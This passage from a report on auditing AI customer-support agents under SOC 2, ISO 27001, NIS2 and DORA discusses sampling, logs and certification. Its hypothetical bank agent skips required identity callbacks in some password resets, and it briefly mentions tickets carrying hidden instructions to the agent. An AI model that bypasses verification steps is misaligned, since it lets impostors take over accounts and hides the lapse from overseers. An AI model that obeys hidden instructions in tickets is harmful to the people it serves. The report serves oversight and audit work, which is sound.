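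Testing the mechanism covers only what the mechanism enforces. If an impostor poses as an employee who has lost their voice and the agent skips the callback, the ticket and the account match, so all four steps would find nothing wrong. Someone has to read the tickets to catch this, and the choice of tickets matters a lot. Suppose the agent skips the callback in 2% of its 25,000 resets, or 500 cases, and three of those resets went to impostors. A random sample of 60 from all resets has a 0.7% chance of including at least one of the three. A random sample of 60 from the 500 skipped callbacks has a 32% chance, but auditors can draw it only if the log records which callbacks the agent skipped.

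The limits on an agent depend on access controls, where auditors already find many of their deviations. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* gives figures from more than 2,000 SOC reports that supported customers' 2024 and 2025 financial audits. Access-related failures made up 40% of the deviations in SOC 2 reports and 52% in SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial accounts. These are shares of deviations, so they don't show how often access controls fail, and EY does not separate agents from employees.

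EY's typical example is an employee who changes roles and keeps the old access. Some companies respond by removing everything except email and basic rights at each role change, so the person has to request other permissions again. The provider could do the same each time it gives the agent a new task, which would remove the tool that an engineer added for a test.

### What auditors ask about AI

*How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024), by the American audit firm Schellman, reported that AI was coming up more and more in the firm's SOC 2 work. Audit firms' public material mostly names topics rather than the documents a client must hand over. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* uses the COSO framework to fit AI risks into the existing SOC 2 criteria. KPMG lists the system description, risk assessment, AI governance and monitoring of matters such as data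 quality and model reliability. Schellman also describes AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents, which covers unauthorised tool calls, formal approvals with a defined owner, plans for AI failures and checks on suppliers.

The last column of the table lists evidence for the support agent that could address each topic. This is an interpretation, and an accountant could reasonably ask for different evidence.

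| Topic | Raised by | Evidence the provider could need |
|---|---|---|
| How the service uses AI | KPMG, EY | The model version in use on each date, and the agent's list of tools |
| Reliability over time | KPMG | Alarms for skipped callbacks, and results of the nightly test tickets |
| Unauthorised tool calls | Schellman | Logs of prompts and tool calls, including refused calls |
| Approval and ownership | Schellman | A dated approval, from a named owner, for each new model or tool |
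| Suppliers | Schellman | The model developer's SOC 2 report, and the provider's notes on what it omits |
| Access | EY | The agent's permissions, who granted them and when they expire |

A provider can't produce most of this evidence afterwards. If it did not record the model version in March, or deleted the prompts after a week, the accountants cannot test the affected months. The provider therefore needs to decide what to keep before the audit period starts, and to protect the personal data in the logs it keeps.

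Some firms now test the agent itself. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own agent platforms had obtained AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks. Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited for such work, argues that ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI but does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. This distinction is correct, though both firms have a commercial interest in the new certificate.

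Even if an agent passed 900 randomly chosen tests of the same kind, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300, at 95% confidence. The AIUC-1 tests cover several kinds of failure, so each kind gets fewer tests. Because the tests are deliberately difficult, they are better than a sample of ordinary tickets at finding weaknesses that an attacker would use, but they don't show what the agent did between January and June.

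### What the AICPA has proposed

The AICPA has not yet adopted any AI-specific criteria or points of focus for SOC 2, but it has proposed some. In a news release of 28 October 2026 (carried by Targeted News Service), it asked for comments on revised Trust Services Criteria by 15 January 2027. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists proposed points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated output, training data and the risks of automated decisions. The proposal would also merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add requirements in areas that need more attention. If the AICPA approves the revised criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

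A point of focus on prompt manipulation would help the bank, because it would give an accountant a reason to ask how the provider deals with hidden text in tickets. But points of focus are only guidance, so a provider could address the new one by adding a sentence to its agent's instructions. The provider and its auditor would then have to decide whether its controls materially meet the criteria, the test that Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* describes. Umesh's list also leaves out tool permissions, agent memory and delegation.

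A separate AICPA proposal from November could matter as much. It would update the criteria for describing the system in a SOC 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). These criteria determine what a company must tell its readers about the service. If they required the description to name any agent that can change customers' records, a provider could not leave its agent out unnoticed.

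Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA has partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 standard, to offer a certification that covers AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA owns the SOC 2 criteria, so its decision to add an agent standard to them supports the view that existing frameworks need additions.

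### "Fast and easy" reports

The AICPA has worried for much of 2026 about the quality of ordinary SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in February, describes dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of small firms that do. Members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group told the magazine that some reports are identical except for the client's logo. They also warned that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on the client's word (inquiry). The vendors say their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and the accountants agree that collecting evidence automatically is better than relying on screenshots.

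According to the Journal of Accountancy's April article *SOC engagements*, contracts between auditors and vendors can threaten independence if they limit an accountant's ability to set the scope and timing of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* points out that a lack of independence also hurts the audited company, because its report loses credibility.

The AICPA followed in May with an alert to peer reviewers, who check other accounting firms' work under its programme. It told them that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where they see signs of elevated risk, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may compare about five engagements from different partners. The engagements are "nonconforming" if the firm did not design its work around each client's risks and the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, according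 to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The firm may then have to revise its quality management or have outsiders review completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews that involve SOC 2 firms.

These problems matter more for agents because the current criteria do not mention agents. A template written for a typical software company will include access reviews and employee background checks, since the criteria and their points of focus cover them. It will include the agent's tools, memory or test tickets only if the company or the accountant thinks to add them. Two providers, one of which lets an agent reset bank accounts, could therefore receive the same template report with the same 25 items tested. Peer reviewers comparing five reports would notice if they were identical, but they would be less likely to notice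 that a carefully tailored report left out the agent.

### How certifiers and supervisors gather evidence

ISO 27001 certifiers also sample, but they examine a management system rather than test a list of controls over a fixed period. They review the company's documents, then interview staff, watch work and read a selection of records. Customers normally see none of this evidence, so a bank learns less from a certificate than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report about whether anybody tested the agent.

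ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard for bodies that certify against ISO 27001, bases the starting figure for audit time on the number of people working under the organisation's control, then adjusts it for factors such as complexity. If the provider replaces 20 technicians with the support agent, the starting figure can fall while the number of resets rises, though a good certifier would add time for complexity.

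NIS2 authorities and financial supervisors can demand more than any auditor. Under Article 32 of NIS2, an authority can inspect an essential entity on site, order a security audit, scan its systems, and ask for documents and the evidence behind earlier audits. Article 50 of DORA lets supervisors see any document or data relevant to their duties and carry out on-site inspections. Either type of authority could ask for all 25,000 log entries. But authorities have few inspectors and can't obtain entries that nobody recorded.

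DORA also requires testing, which provides better evidence about agents than sampling does. At least once a year, most financial firms must test the systems that support critical or important functions. Larger firms selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. These testers could send the support agent tickets with hidden instructions, but only if the bank had classified the agent's function as critical or important and included it in the test.

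As of early December 2026, no accreditation body and no authority that enforces NIS2 or DORA appears to have published guidance on auditing an agent. BaFin's advice that examiners should be able to see AI logs comes closest, but it does not mention agents. The DFSA's paper covers agents, though it creates no duties. It focuses on the whole deployed system, including what the system can access and what authority it holds, rather than on the model alone. An auditor could sensibly start there too, since the same model is much more dangerous with a reset tool that works on any account.

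### What a SOC 2 report promises

Defenders of SOC 2 can fairly object that critics expect too much from it. The accountants give an opinion on whether the controls provided reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments to customers, not on whether every action was correct. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that the AICPA insists a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Even when technicians made the resets, an auditor who tested 25 of them did not promise that the other 25,000 were right. Reports are also restricted to readers who know enough about the service to interpret them, and those readers can check whether the agent is in scope.

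Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, the DORA standard on technology contracts, a financial firm must not rely solely on third-party certificates and reports over time for critical or important functions. If it uses them, it must make sure that they cover the key systems and controls and include tests of whether those controls worked. A SOC 2 report that left out the agent would not meet those conditions, nor would a Type 1 report, which does not test whether controls worked.

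The bank can also have the examination cover the agent's behaviour. SOC 2 measures controls against the company's commitments, so if the provider promised in its contract that the agent will reset only the account of the employee who sent the ticket, the accountants could test its controls against that promise. The bank could also follow Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) and ask for the auditor's peer review report and whether the auditor has ties to a tool provider.

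This defence is much weaker for customers without a bank's staff or legal duties. A chain of clothing shops that buys a support agent from a 30-person firm may not know to ask which systems the report covers. If the report doesn't mention the agent, even a careful reader cannot tell whether the accountants tested it, overlooked it or never knew it existed.
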